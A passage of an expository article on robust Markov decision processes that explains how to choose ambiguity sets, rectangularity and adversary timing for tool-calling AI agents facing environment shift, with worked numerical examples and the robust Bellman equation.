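# Choosing ambiguity sets for environment shift when AI agents are deployed

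## Robust Markov decision processes and the choice they require

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for planning a sequence of actions when the planner does not know exactly how likely each outcome is. The planner starts with a set of environments that seem plausible, then looks for the way of acting whose worst result over that set is best. The method began in operations research, with problems such as stock control and aircraft routing. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it because their agents often learn in one environment and work in another. Someone has to choose the set, because the method does not specify it, and two agents planned against different sets can behave quite differently in the same situation.

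### States, actions and probabilities

The underlying model, the Markov decision process (MDP), dates from the late 1940s and 1950s. An MDP can describe, for example, a software agent that handles customers' requests by calling tools such as a search service, a database and a payment interface. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, which records the request, what the agent has found so far and whether its last call failed. The agent chooses an action $a$, such as querying the database. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$, which might be 1 for a settled request and 0 otherwise.

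The transition kernel $P$ is the table of probabilities for these moves, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If a database that failed a minute ago is more likely to fail again, the state has to include the recent failure, or the table will give the wrong probabilities.

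A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general it may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may randomize. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now count $\gamma^t$ times its face value. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, observes that one can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability, at each step, that the process stops with nothing more to earn. For the tool agent that would be a customer closing the window. The ordinary objective is then

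$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi,P), \qquad R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\;\big|\;\pi,P\,\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that policy $\pi$ can produce under kernel $P$, and $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return. When the kernel is known, standard algorithms can find an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, regardless of the history.

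Developers rarely know the kernel, so they plan with a nominal model, a single best estimate $\hat P$. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), this model can be either a factory-set approximation or a simulator of the real system. But the best policy for $\hat P$ may perform poorly under a nearby kernel. Nilim and El Ghaoui cite this sensitivity in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* as their reason for wanting a different objective.

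### The robust objective

The robust version replaces the single kernel with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every kernel the designer treats as plausible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi,P).$$

For each policy, the inner minimization finds the kernel in the set under which that policy earns least. The policy's return under that kernel is its robust value, and the outer maximization picks the policy with the highest robust value. A simple ambiguity set, which Grand-Clément uses as a first illustration, contains all kernels whose every entry is within $\epsilon$ of the estimate $\hat P$. The designer can make $\epsilon$ smaller for transitions with many observations.

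Many papers call an ambiguity set an "uncertainty set". *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows a convention from decision analysis in which uncertainty concerns random quantities whose probabilities are known, and ambiguity concerns the probabilities themselves. For example, an agent faces uncertainty when a tool is known to fail one time in ten, and ambiguity when nobody has measured the tool's failure rate.

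The inner minimization is often described as the move of an adversary, also called "nature", who sees the policy and then picks the worst kernel in the set. No actual opponent has to exist. The description is useful because the order of play matters. The agent commits to its policy before the adversary picks, so it cannot rely on getting a favorable kernel. Suilen, Badings and colleagues write in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst-case value is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve under any kernel in the set.

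However, the set has no weights, so a kernel that the designer regards as barely possible counts as much in the minimum as the nominal model does. Suilen and colleagues warn that when some kernels are far more likely than others, ignoring the difference can make the result overly conservative.

### A single tool call

Suppose the agent has one request and must choose between two ways to handle it. It can call a tool that settles the request with probability $p$, earning a reward of 1 if the call works and 0 if it does not. Or it can assemble the answer more slowly from records it already holds, for a certain reward of 0.8. The developers estimate that $p$ is 0.9 and consider anything from 0.7 to 0.95 plausible.

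A nominal planner calls the tool because 0.9 exceeds 0.8, but a robust planner uses the tool's worst case, 0.7, and therefore takes the slower route. Randomizing does not help the robust planner, because a policy that calls the tool with probability $x$ has robust value $0.7x+0.8(1-x)=0.8-0.1x$, which is highest at $x=0$.

The robust planner gives up 0.1 per request if the estimate of 0.9 was right, and saves 0.1 if the true rate is 0.7. A planner that treated every value between 0.7 and 0.95 as equally likely would use the average rate, 0.825, and call the tool, though by a thin margin. So the same information about the tool leads to opposite decisions, depending on whether the planner uses the average of the range or its lowest value.

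The robust planner's decision depends only on the lower end of the range. Raising the upper end from 0.95 to 0.99 changes nothing, but raising the lower end from 0.7 to 0.81 makes the planner call the tool. The decision therefore depends on whether the developers set the lower end above or below 0.8, and the estimate of 0.9 does not determine which they should choose.

The robust planner's choice also depends on what happens after a failure. If the agent can retry failed calls, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ for each extra attempt, always calling the tool has the value $V=p+(1-p)\gamma V$, so $V=p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. At the pessimistic $p=0.7$ this is about 0.96, well above 0.8, so the planner now calls the tool, although it refused before with the same range of probabilities. This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If failures come from an outage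 that lasts all afternoon, retrying is worth much less, and the model needs a state for the outage. The agent's caution therefore depends on where in the task the uncertain probabilities occur, as well as on the size of the ambiguity set.

### What the doubt is about

A range such as 0.7 to 0.95 can represent three different kinds of ignorance, which need different remedies.

The developers may have seen too few calls. Nine successes in ten calls and 900 in 1,000 both give an estimated success rate of 0.9, but the standard error is about 0.095 for the smaller sample and 0.0095 for the larger. Planning makes the problem worse than the standard error suggests. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes the "optimizer's curse": a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, so results are on average worse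 than estimated. In a sequential problem, the skewed estimate affects the whole planning period. More observations of the same system reduce this kind of uncertainty, and statistical methods can use the number of observations to set a range for the success rate.

Simulators raise a different problem. Ten thousand simulated calls give a very precise estimate of the simulated tool's success rate but don't show whether the real tool resembles it. The test server may lack the real server's rate limits, for instance, and a confidence interval computed from simulated runs would then be narrow but wrong. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) notes that a policy optimized in a simulator can become specialized to the simulated dynamics and then perform poorly on the real system. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds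 that the real system may depend on hidden variables that the simulator leaves out. Its behaviour then appears to depend on the past, and no single table over the simulator's states describes it.

The environment can also change after deployment, for example when the tool's provider ships a new version or traffic doubles. Even a designer who knows last month's success rate exactly needs some view of what could change and by how much. One remedy is to draw the unknown parameters at random in the simulator, so that the policy trains on many versions of the environment, but *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* shows that this can fail when each training run keeps its draw fixed. As the run goes on, the policy gathers evidence about the parameters, the ambiguity fades, and the policy specializes to its own estimate. In a financial hedging problem with uncertain volatility, a policy trained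 this way became less robust as its ambiguity decayed, which left it less prepared for a change of regime late in the run. The paper instead designs the simulation so that ambiguity settles at a steady level rather than vanishing.

Agents cause some changes in their environment. For example, a website may tighten its rate limits because agents call it too often. An ambiguity set fixed in advance does not describe how these changes depend on the agent's behavior.

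### From polytopes to confidence regions

Histories of robust MDPs usually start with Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, although Silver (1963) had already taken up the problem in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave treated unknown transition probabilities in two ways. The first was a game, with algorithms for the pessimistic "max-min" case and for the optimistic "max-max" case, in which the kernel most favourable to the planner applies. The second was Bayesian, with the planner starting from a probability distribution over kernels. The pessimistic and optimistic policies from the game supplied lower and upper bounds for the Bayesian search.

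The Bayesian approach requires a full prior distribution over the kernel, which Nilim and El Ghaoui considered hard to provide in practice, while the game requires only a set of kernels. For some decades that set was typically a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, White and Eldeib (1994) thought such inequalities well suited to expressing confidence limits and statements of likelihood in ordinary language. For example, "the tool works at least seven times in ten" can be written as a linear inequality.

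Between about 2002 and 2005, two independent lines of work built ambiguity sets from statistical confidence regions instead of the polytopes used earlier. Iyengar, whose report appeared as a journal article in 2005, objected that earlier authors took a polytope as given and did not discuss how to construct it. Nilim and El Ghaoui objected to the polytopes themselves, because general ones add a lot of computation, while simple intervals around each probability can represent statistical error badly and lead to very conservative policies. Both showed that planning against their sets takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. This result relies on an independence condition called rectangularity, under which the adversary's choice in one situation does not restrict its choice in another.

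Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also tried the method on a path-planning problem. Even with a crude guess at the uncertainty level, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal strategy. That is encouraging for designers who have no good way to set the level. However, robust strategies are designed to improve worst-case time, and the comparison doesn't show how much travel time the strategy adds on an ordinary day.

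In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) link the ambiguity set more closely to a performance guarantee. They use past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. The policy with the best worst-case performance over that region then achieves at least that worst-case performance with confidence of at least $1-\beta$.

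### What the guarantee rests on

The reasoning behind such promises is short. Let $P^0$ be the true kernel and $z^*$ the robust value of the chosen policy $\pi^*$. If $P^0$ lies in the set, the minimum over the set cannot exceed the return under $P^0$, so the agent earns at least $z^*$. When the designer builds the set from random data, it follows that

$$\Pr\big(R(\pi^*,P^0)\ge z^*\big)\;\ge\;\Pr\big(P^0\in\mathcal{P}\big).$$

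Grand-Clément sets this as an exercise, which assumes that the data come from one true kernel and that this kernel stays constant. The inequality therefore accounts for limited data. It does not guarantee anything about a simulator that differs from the real system, or a tool that changes next month, unless the designer has widened the set for other reasons to include those possibilities.

In the tool-call example, the guarantee depends on the range developers choose for the tool's success rate. If they choose 0.82 to 0.95, the robust planner calls the tool, with a guaranteed return of 0.82. If an update then cuts the true rate to 0.6, the agent earns only 0.6. This does not contradict any theorem, because the true kernel is outside the ambiguity set. A true rate of 0.97 is also outside the range, but the agent then earns more than the guaranteed 0.82.

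Making every ambiguity set very large makes the guarantee safe but nearly worthless, since the agent prepares for environments that will not occur. Wang and colleagues describe the balance in terms of the adversary's power. An adversary that is too weak misses changes the agent will face, and one that is too strong makes the agent impractically cautious. They also remark that the literature tends not to discuss this choice, and that a practitioner looking for guidance would be "quickly and justifiably lost". Russel's *Beyond Confidence Regions* argues that the confidence regions normally used as ambiguity sets are themselves overly conservative.

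A designer who adopts the method has several things to settle, most naturally in this order:

1. Which parts of the environment may shift, and whether the unknown kernel stays the same throughout deployment or may change from step to step.
2. Whether shifts in different situations go together. Two tools that run on the same server will probably slow down at the same time, and a set that treats them as independent includes combinations that may never happen.
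3. What shape the set has around the nominal model, and how large its radius is.
4. How to detect that the resulting policy is too cautious, and what to change if it is.
5. What counts as a state and a transition when the agent is a language model that reads free text and calls tools whose outputs nobody can list in advance.
6. Whether the agent's own behaviour alters the environment it will later face, in which case the right set may depend on the policy that the designer is trying to choose.

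## Deciding what may shift and when it may shift

An ambiguity set contains the kernels a designer considers possible, but it doesn't specify how the environment moves among them. The real kernel could stay the same or be a different member of the set every hour. The imagined adversary could pick it with or without knowing the agent's latest action. These assumptions can matter as much as the set itself. In a small example below, the same two kernels give a guaranteed return of 4.29, 2.37 or 0, depending on how often the adversary picks and what it has seen.

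### Which parts of the model are in doubt

Developers can usually trust most of a kernel. A tool agent's developers know what happens when the agent rereads its own notes, but they know much less about what happens when it calls an outside service. They can fix the rows they trust at their nominal values, so that the adversary cannot change them.

Rewards can also shift, for instance when a provider raises its price per call. If only the rewards are unknown, the problem is fairly easy. Grand-Clément shows that some optimal policy is then stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, and that mathematical programming can find it even for coupled sets. The problem is much harder when the transitions are unknown too. In general it is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently), even when both sets are s-rectangular and convex. The difficulty comes from rewards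 that depend on the next state, and the problem becomes tractable if they depend only on the current state and action. Developers who expect both prices and reliability to shift therefore have a reason to attach the price to the call rather than to its outcome.

### A kernel that never changes

Grand-Clément returns several times to an example with three states, which one can read as an agent choosing a request format. The agent starts in state $s_0$ and sends a request in either the old format or the new one. The server accepts exactly one of the two, and the developers don't know which. An accepted request leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and a rejected request leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. From either state the agent returns to $s_0$ and sends another request. The ambiguity set contains two kernels, one for each version of the server.

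Rewards can arrive only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. An agent that always guessed right would earn $\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots=\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is 4.74 when $\gamma=0.9$.

A stationary policy sends the old format with some fixed probability $x$ every time. Under the less favorable kernel it succeeds with probability $\min\{x,1-x\}$, so the best choice is $x=1/2$, which guarantees

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 2.37.$$

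If the server's version stays the same throughout deployment, the agent can do much better. It tosses a coin for the first request and looks at the result. One reply reveals which format works, and the agent uses that format from then on. This policy guarantees

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx 4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee more, because no first guess succeeds more than half the time under both kernels, and every later reward is already at its maximum.

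The gain from learning depends on how long the agent has to use what it learned. With $\gamma=0.5$, which corresponds to an average run of two steps, the learning policy guarantees 0.42, compared with 0.33 for the stationary policy.

The gain from learning also depends on a gap in the set. If the developers replace the two versions with a range, so that the old format works with any probability $p$ between 0 and 1 and the new format with probability $1-p$, the adversary can fix $p=1/2$. Each format then works half the time whatever the agent does, past replies carry no useful information, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the set is s-rectangular, compact and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), some stationary policy is optimal even among policies with full memory. An agent facing such a set may still benefit from learning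 when the true kernel is a favorable one, but learning does not raise its guarantee. Developers who know that a server runs one of two versions therefore get a lower guarantee if they fill in the range between them for convenience.

### A kernel that can change

Now suppose the service runs on many machines, some with the old version and some with the new, and each request may reach any of them. The agent can't reliably infer from one reply which version will handle the next request. If an adversary may switch kernels before every request, the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time, and its best guarantee is 2.37.

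The policy that learns once and then commits gets only $\gamma/2=0.45$ here, because the adversary lets the first coin toss stand and then makes every later request fail. Planning for change when the server is fixed lowers the guarantee by 1.92 from the best achievable, and planning for a fixed server when it can change happens to lower it by the same amount in this example.

Real services often fall between these extremes, with a handful of releases a year. Suppose the agent in the same example tosses a coin to choose its first format, then sends whichever format its latest reply showed to be working. Each version change loses it one reward, and earlier losses matter more because of discounting. This policy guarantees 3.56 if the version can change at most once, 2.49 with up to three changes, and 2.10 with up to four, which is less than the 2.37 guaranteed by tossing a coin every time. So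 a release schedule, or even a credible limit on the number of releases, can determine whether an agent should rely on recent experience.

Limiting the size of each change can have a similar effect. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), the adversary controls physical parameters and can move them only a short distance at each step, whereas ordinary robust training lets it jump to any allowed values. This limit is easy to add to existing robust learning algorithms because it only narrows the search for the worst parameters at each step. The paper's motivation is that real disturbances are correlated and take time to develop, and that policies trained against unlimited jumps are too cautious.

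Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, describe the range between fixed and changing kernels using stickiness, which is whether a value stays in force once the adversary has picked it. They illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade causes a drift whose strength is unknown but constant, so its value sticks from the start. Wind keeps changing, so its value never sticks. In an intermediate case, a city tries several positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one, so the value sticks only after that. Each uncertain quantity can have its own stickiness, so the developers of an agent that depends on several services can treat a database they control differently from an outside payment interface.

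### What the adversary has seen

If the kernel can change, the designer must also specify when in each step the adversary picks it. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases, in which the adversary commits to a whole kernel before seeing the current state, chooses after seeing the state but not the action, or chooses after seeing both. Waiting never leaves the adversary worse off, so each extra piece of information either lowers the agent's guarantee or leaves it unchanged.

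In the request-format example, an adversary that has seen the action can choose the kernel that rejects the format the agent sent. The guarantee therefore falls to zero, even though neither original kernel rejects both formats.

| How the adversary picks the kernel | Best guaranteed return, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Once, before deployment | 4.29 |
| At every step, before the action | 2.37 |
| At every step, after the action | 0 |

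Seeing the state makes no difference in this example, because only one state has an uncertain kernel.

Ou and Bi use the same idea to interpret the two standard kinds of rectangular set. An sa-rectangular set in effect lets the adversary see the action before it chooses, while an s-rectangular set makes it choose for all actions in a state together. The right choice of set depends on how the environment produces its outcomes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock each day without knowing the demand. Customers do not see the order, so an adversary that picks demand should not see it either. Otherwise it can make demand low after every large order and high after every small one, a pattern with no plausible cause. At a road junction, turning left and going straight take a car into different traffic, so Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable to let the uncertainty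 after each action vary separately.

The timing of the adversary's choice can make a large difference to the value. In a small example with a coupled set, Bovy and colleagues find a value of 150 if the adversary must choose before the agent acts and 30 if it chooses afterwards.

### When rectangularity costs nothing

Coupled sets let a designer rule out implausible combinations. Suppose two search tools have separate providers, and the developers are confident that the tools will never both be down at once. In a static environment, an agent that finds one tool down can then count on the other.

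If the adversary can change the kernel at every step after seeing the state, knowing that only one tool is down at a time does not improve the guarantee. The adversary picks a kernel with the first tool down whenever the agent is about to use it, and a kernel with the second tool down once the agent has switched. The developers' assumption holds at every step, yet the agent never finds a working tool. The coupling between rows does not constrain the adversary because only the current state's row affects what happens next, and the adversary can pick a new kernel before any other row matters.

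The precise statement uses the s-rectangular extension of a set $\mathcal{P}$, which is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. To build the extension, the designer collects the rows that some kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ allows for each state, and then combines rows for different states in every possible way:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})=\prod_{s}\{P(s)\;:\;P\in\mathcal{P}\}.$$

Grand-Clément proves that, for any compact set $\mathcal{P}$, the best guarantee against an adversary that picks a kernel after seeing each state equals the best guarantee a stationary policy can achieve against a fixed kernel in $\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})$. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the sa-rectangular extension, which combines rows freely across state-action pairs. A designer who expects this kind of change therefore loses nothing by planning with the rectangular extension,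 and efficient algorithms exist for rectangular sets. In a static environment, planning with the extension can substantially weaken the guarantee, and the price of rectangularity measures that loss.

A second example from the notes shows what the extension adds. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and a single action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The agent starts in $s_0$ and earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One kernel sends the agent to $s_0$ from either state, another sends it to $s_1$ from either state, and the ambiguity set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures.

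Every fixed kernel in this set yields a positive return. A kernel that leads to $s_0$ with probability $\lambda$ gives

$$R=\lambda+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big),$$

and with $\gamma=0.9$ the lowest value is about 4.99, at $\lambda\approx 0.47$. But an adversary that alternates can send the agent to $s_1$, then to $s_0$, then to $s_1$ again. The state changes at every step and the return is exactly 0.

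The s-rectangular extension contains a fixed kernel with the same effect, which sends $s_0$ to $s_1$ and $s_1$ to $s_0$. The designer excluded this kernel from the original set, in which both states always share one row, but the adversary reproduces its effect by switching kernels over time.

Here the adversary does not need to see the current state, because it can infer the state from its previous move. When transitions are random and the set is coupled, an adversary that chooses before seeing the state must act on a belief about where the agent is, like a planner with incomplete observations. The agent can sometimes exploit this uncertainty. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best stationary policy guarantees $3/10$, while a policy that behaves differently at the first step, when the adversary does not know the starting state, guarantees $5/16$.

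For an agent that ignores the past, timing matters less than these examples may suggest. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value under fixed and history-dependent kernels whenever dynamic programming computes that value correctly, as it does for every compact rectangular set. Whether the kernel is fixed or varies over time therefore matters when the set is coupled, or when it has gaps and the agent can learn.

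### Where dynamic programming works

Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Nearly all algorithms for robust MDPs depend on it, so a designer needs to know whether a chosen adversary permits it. Wang and colleagues answer this question for 36 combinations, made up of nine pairings of agent and adversary, each under four sets of assumptions about the ambiguity set and about whether the agent may randomize. The agent may use its whole history, only the current state and the time, or only the current state, and the adversary has the same three options. The solution of the robust Bellman equation, which the next section explains, equals the best guaranteed return in 31 of the 36 combinations and can be lower in the other five.

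| Ambiguity set | Agent's choices | Pairings that work | Pairings that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Randomized or deterministic | 9 of 9 | None |
| s-rectangular, convex | Randomized | 9 of 9 | None |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Randomized | 7 of 9 | Agent uses history or time, kernel is static |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | 6 of 9 | The same two, and agent uses history while the kernel depends on time |

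In all five failures, the agent can use information that the adversary cannot. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to learning. In their account, the agent can experiment on an adversary that cannot respond, much as a gambler tests slot machines, and the Bellman equation does not account for what the agent learns. Their main counterexample has the same structure as the request-format problem, except that a rejected request carries a penalty of 1. The Bellman equation gives a value of 0, but a policy that guesses once and then adjusts earns $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 3.84 when $\gamma=0.9$.

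Learning does not always require memory. In another of their counterexamples, a policy that depends only on the current state and the time step guarantees 1.2, while the Bellman equation gives 1. The policy's first action always leaves the starting state under one of the two kernels and never leaves it under the other. If the agent is still in the starting state one step later, it must be facing the second kernel, and the policy prescribes the right action for that state and time.

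The failures with deterministic policies partly have a different cause, which is that a predictable agent is at a disadvantage against an s-rectangular adversary. A ban on randomizing can still make sense, as in medicine, where Wang and colleagues note that assigning treatments at random is often neither legal nor ethical. Memory can then make up for the lack of randomization. In one counterexample, the run begins with a random event that has no other importance, and the agent bases its later actions on the outcome. An adversary that does not remember the event cannot predict those actions, so the agent gains from being unpredictable even though it learns nothing about the kernel.

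The most practically relevant failure occurs with a static kernel and an agent with memory. For this case, a policy from the same authors explores and then exploits. The agent tries every action in every state, estimates the kernel from the results, and then follows the ordinary optimal policy for its estimate. Exploration takes $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps, which is 10 steps when $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 when $\gamma=0.9999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss per step relative to the best possible guarantee goes to zero.

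The proof assumes that, under every kernel in the set, the agent can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time. This excludes environments where a mistake is permanent. An agent that can delete a customer's records should not try every action in every state, no matter how long it has to benefit from the results. At $\gamma=0.99$, ten steps of exploration would not cover even a small tool environment, so the result matters mainly for very long deployments.

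### Hidden variables

A variable missing from the state makes the environment appear to depend on the past and can push a success rate well outside the range the developers allowed.

Suppose a tool works 95% of the time in normal operation and 30% of the time during an outage, and about one call in thirteen falls in an outage. Its overall success rate is then 90%. If the agent's state doesn't record whether there is an outage, the developers might estimate 90% from their logs and allow a range of 85% to 95%. But after a single failed call, the chance of being in an outage rises to 54%. If outages last from one call to the next, the next call has a 60% chance of working, far below the range.

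If the developers cannot add the missing variable to the state, Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary, which may pick a different kernel after every sequence of events. It can reproduce a hidden variable's effects if the ambiguity set is wide enough. In the outage example, the range has to reach down to 0.3 because the success probability falls close to that after a run of failures. Dynamic programming works in all twelve of the combinations with a history-dependent adversary, so computation is not an obstacle.

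The drawback is that the agent also prepares for hidden variables that change in whatever way harms it most, such as an outage that begins whenever it needs the tool. A stationary policy is optimal in this worst case, so the agent has no reason to treat a recent failure as evidence of an outage, although in reality it would be.

Other decision-makers can also act as hidden variables. Wang and colleagues describe a bidding agent trained in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid and honest bidding is a sound strategy. Its operators then deploy it in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Competitors may now study the agent's past bids and adapt, so the environment's response depends on a history that the agent's state does not record. Modelling how each competitor learns could be too complex, but a history-dependent adversary is a workable approximation.

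A designer can instead model the hidden state explicitly with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent infers the state from observations. The choice between static and changing kernels can then affect the value. Iyengar showed that the two give the same value for fully observed problems with sa-rectangular sets. Bovy and colleagues construct an sa-rectangular problem with hidden states in which the static value is $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the changing value is $65\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the equivalence does not hold in general when states are hidden. An agent with incomplete observations has to rely on memory, and an adversary that can choose the kernel again can exploit what has already happened.

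### From facts about a deployment to an adversary

A designer can settle most of these choices by asking ordinary questions about each service or process the deployed agent depends on.

1. **Can it change before the next time the developers retrain or replan?** If they control the version and have frozen it, the kernel is static. If changes come as a few announced releases, they can plan for a static kernel between releases, or for a limited number of switches when the dates are uncertain. If the provider updates without notice, or the service depends on fluctuating traffic, the kernel should be free to change at every step.
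2. **Does anything that affects the outcome remain invisible to the agent?** Logs can help here. If a tool's success rate differs after a failure and after a success, the state is missing something. Developers should add it where they can. Otherwise they need a history-dependent adversary, with a set that covers the success rate under each hidden condition and not just the average.
3. **Can the environment react to the action before it determines the outcome?** Server load and customer demand usually cannot, at least within a single step, and the adversary should then choose before the action. If a person or a filter inspects each request, or if different actions lead to unrelated systems, letting it choose after the action is more realistic.
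4. **What does the agent remember from one task to the next?** A static kernel helps an agent with memory. If the developers wipe the memory after every request in the format example, the agent can guarantee only 2.37, even though the server never changes. If memory lasts for one task, the relevant horizon for learning is the length of that task.
5. **Can the agent undo a failed experiment?** If so, and if the kernel is static and tasks are long, a policy that explores first is worth considering. If not, the developers should gather the evidence themselves before deployment and use it to shrink the set.

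When the answers are unclear, it is safer to assume the stronger adversary, because a guarantee against it also holds against every weaker one. But the developers should first compute the values under both adversaries. They can stop investigating if the two values are close, but if they are as far apart as 4.29 and 2.37, asking the provider about its release schedule may help more than further work on the policy.

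## Rectangular sets and why they can be solved

Comparing two adversaries in this way requires computing guaranteed returns, and no efficient method is known for doing this with ambiguity sets in general. Rectangular sets are the main exception, because a planner can find the worst case one state at a time.

### What each kind of set lets the adversary do

An ambiguity set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

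$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s .$$

Each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ lists the next-state probabilities for all the actions in state $s$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is sa-rectangular if it factors over state-action pairs, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, where each member of $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is a single distribution over next states. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore s-rectangular.

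Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test, which combines any two kernels in the set into a third by copying the rows for some states from the first and the remaining rows from the second. The set is s-rectangular exactly when the third kernel always belongs to it.

Suppose an agent can answer a query with either of two search tools. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can make both tools as bad as their individual limits allow. With an s-rectangular set, the designer can also limit the tools' combined deterioration, for example if both draw on one server. The adversary then has to divide that deterioration between them.

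Neither kind of set can express that a tool is equally reliable wherever the agent calls it. If the agent uses the same search tool in a hundred different states, a rectangular set treats the tool's success rates in those states as a hundred unrelated unknowns. The adversary can then make the tool work when the agent is drafting an answer and fail when the agent is checking it.

### A term from economics

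Satia and Lave used what are now called sa-rectangular sets in 1973, but the word "rectangular" came from economists studying choice under ambiguity. In *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003), Epstein and Schneider applied it to sets of probability distributions over whole sequences of events, crediting the term to Chen and Epstein's *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (2002). Iyengar then built a theory of robust dynamic programming on this economic work.

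Epstein and Schneider wanted preferences to be dynamically consistent. This means that if two plans agree up to now, and one will look at least as good as the other whatever the decision-maker learns next, the decision-maker must rank that plan at least as high today. They proved that, given their other axioms, this holds only if the set of distributions is rectangular and the decision-maker updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its beliefs about the next event with its beliefs about what follows.

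An urn shows how much this can add. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and first announces only whether it is green. The chance that it is green is between 0 and 2/3. If it is not green, the chance that it is red is between 1/3 and 1. These two chances are linked, because a green chance of 2/3 means there are no blue balls, so any ball that is not green must be red. A rectangular set also allows a green chance of 2/3 together with a 1/3 chance that a ball that is not green is red. The overall chance of red is then 1/9, even though a third of the balls are red.

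Epstein and Schneider describe the smallest rectangular set containing a given set as the enlargement needed for backward induction to work. Backward induction also makes rectangular robust MDPs solvable.

### The robust Bellman equation

Start with a fixed stationary policy $\pi$ and an adversary that wants its return to be as low as possible. In state $s$, the adversary's choice of rows affects the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next states. If the set is s-rectangular, it has no effect on which rows are available elsewhere. The adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP, with the same states as the agent's. Its "actions" in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary dynamic programming solves it and gives the policy's worst-case value from each state:

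$$v^{\pi}(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^{\pi}(s')\big).$$

To find the best policy, the agent also maximizes over its action probabilities in each state. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

$$v^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^{*}(s')\big).$$

For an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can minimize separately for each action, and the equation becomes

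$$v^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^{*}(s')\big).$$

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the inner minimization as a local optimization problem at a given state and action.

The robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution for any compact set, rectangular or not. If two guesses at the values differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, substituting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. This is because the right-hand side averages the next-state values, multiplies them by $\gamma$, and then takes a minimum and a maximum, neither of which can widen the gap. Repeated substitution therefore shrinks the gap between any two guesses toward zero.

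The robust Bellman equation finds the worst rows for each state separately. In an s-rectangular set, those rows together form a kernel in the set, so the agent could receive the computed value. In a coupled set, the combined kernel may lie outside the set, and the equation can then give a value below the true guarantee.

### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration turns the substitution argument into an algorithm:

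1. Start with any guess $v^0$, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state, find the adversary's worst response to the agent's possible choices, using the current guess for the next-state values.
3. Record the value of the agent's best choice against that response. This step, called a backup, gives the state's entry in the new guess.
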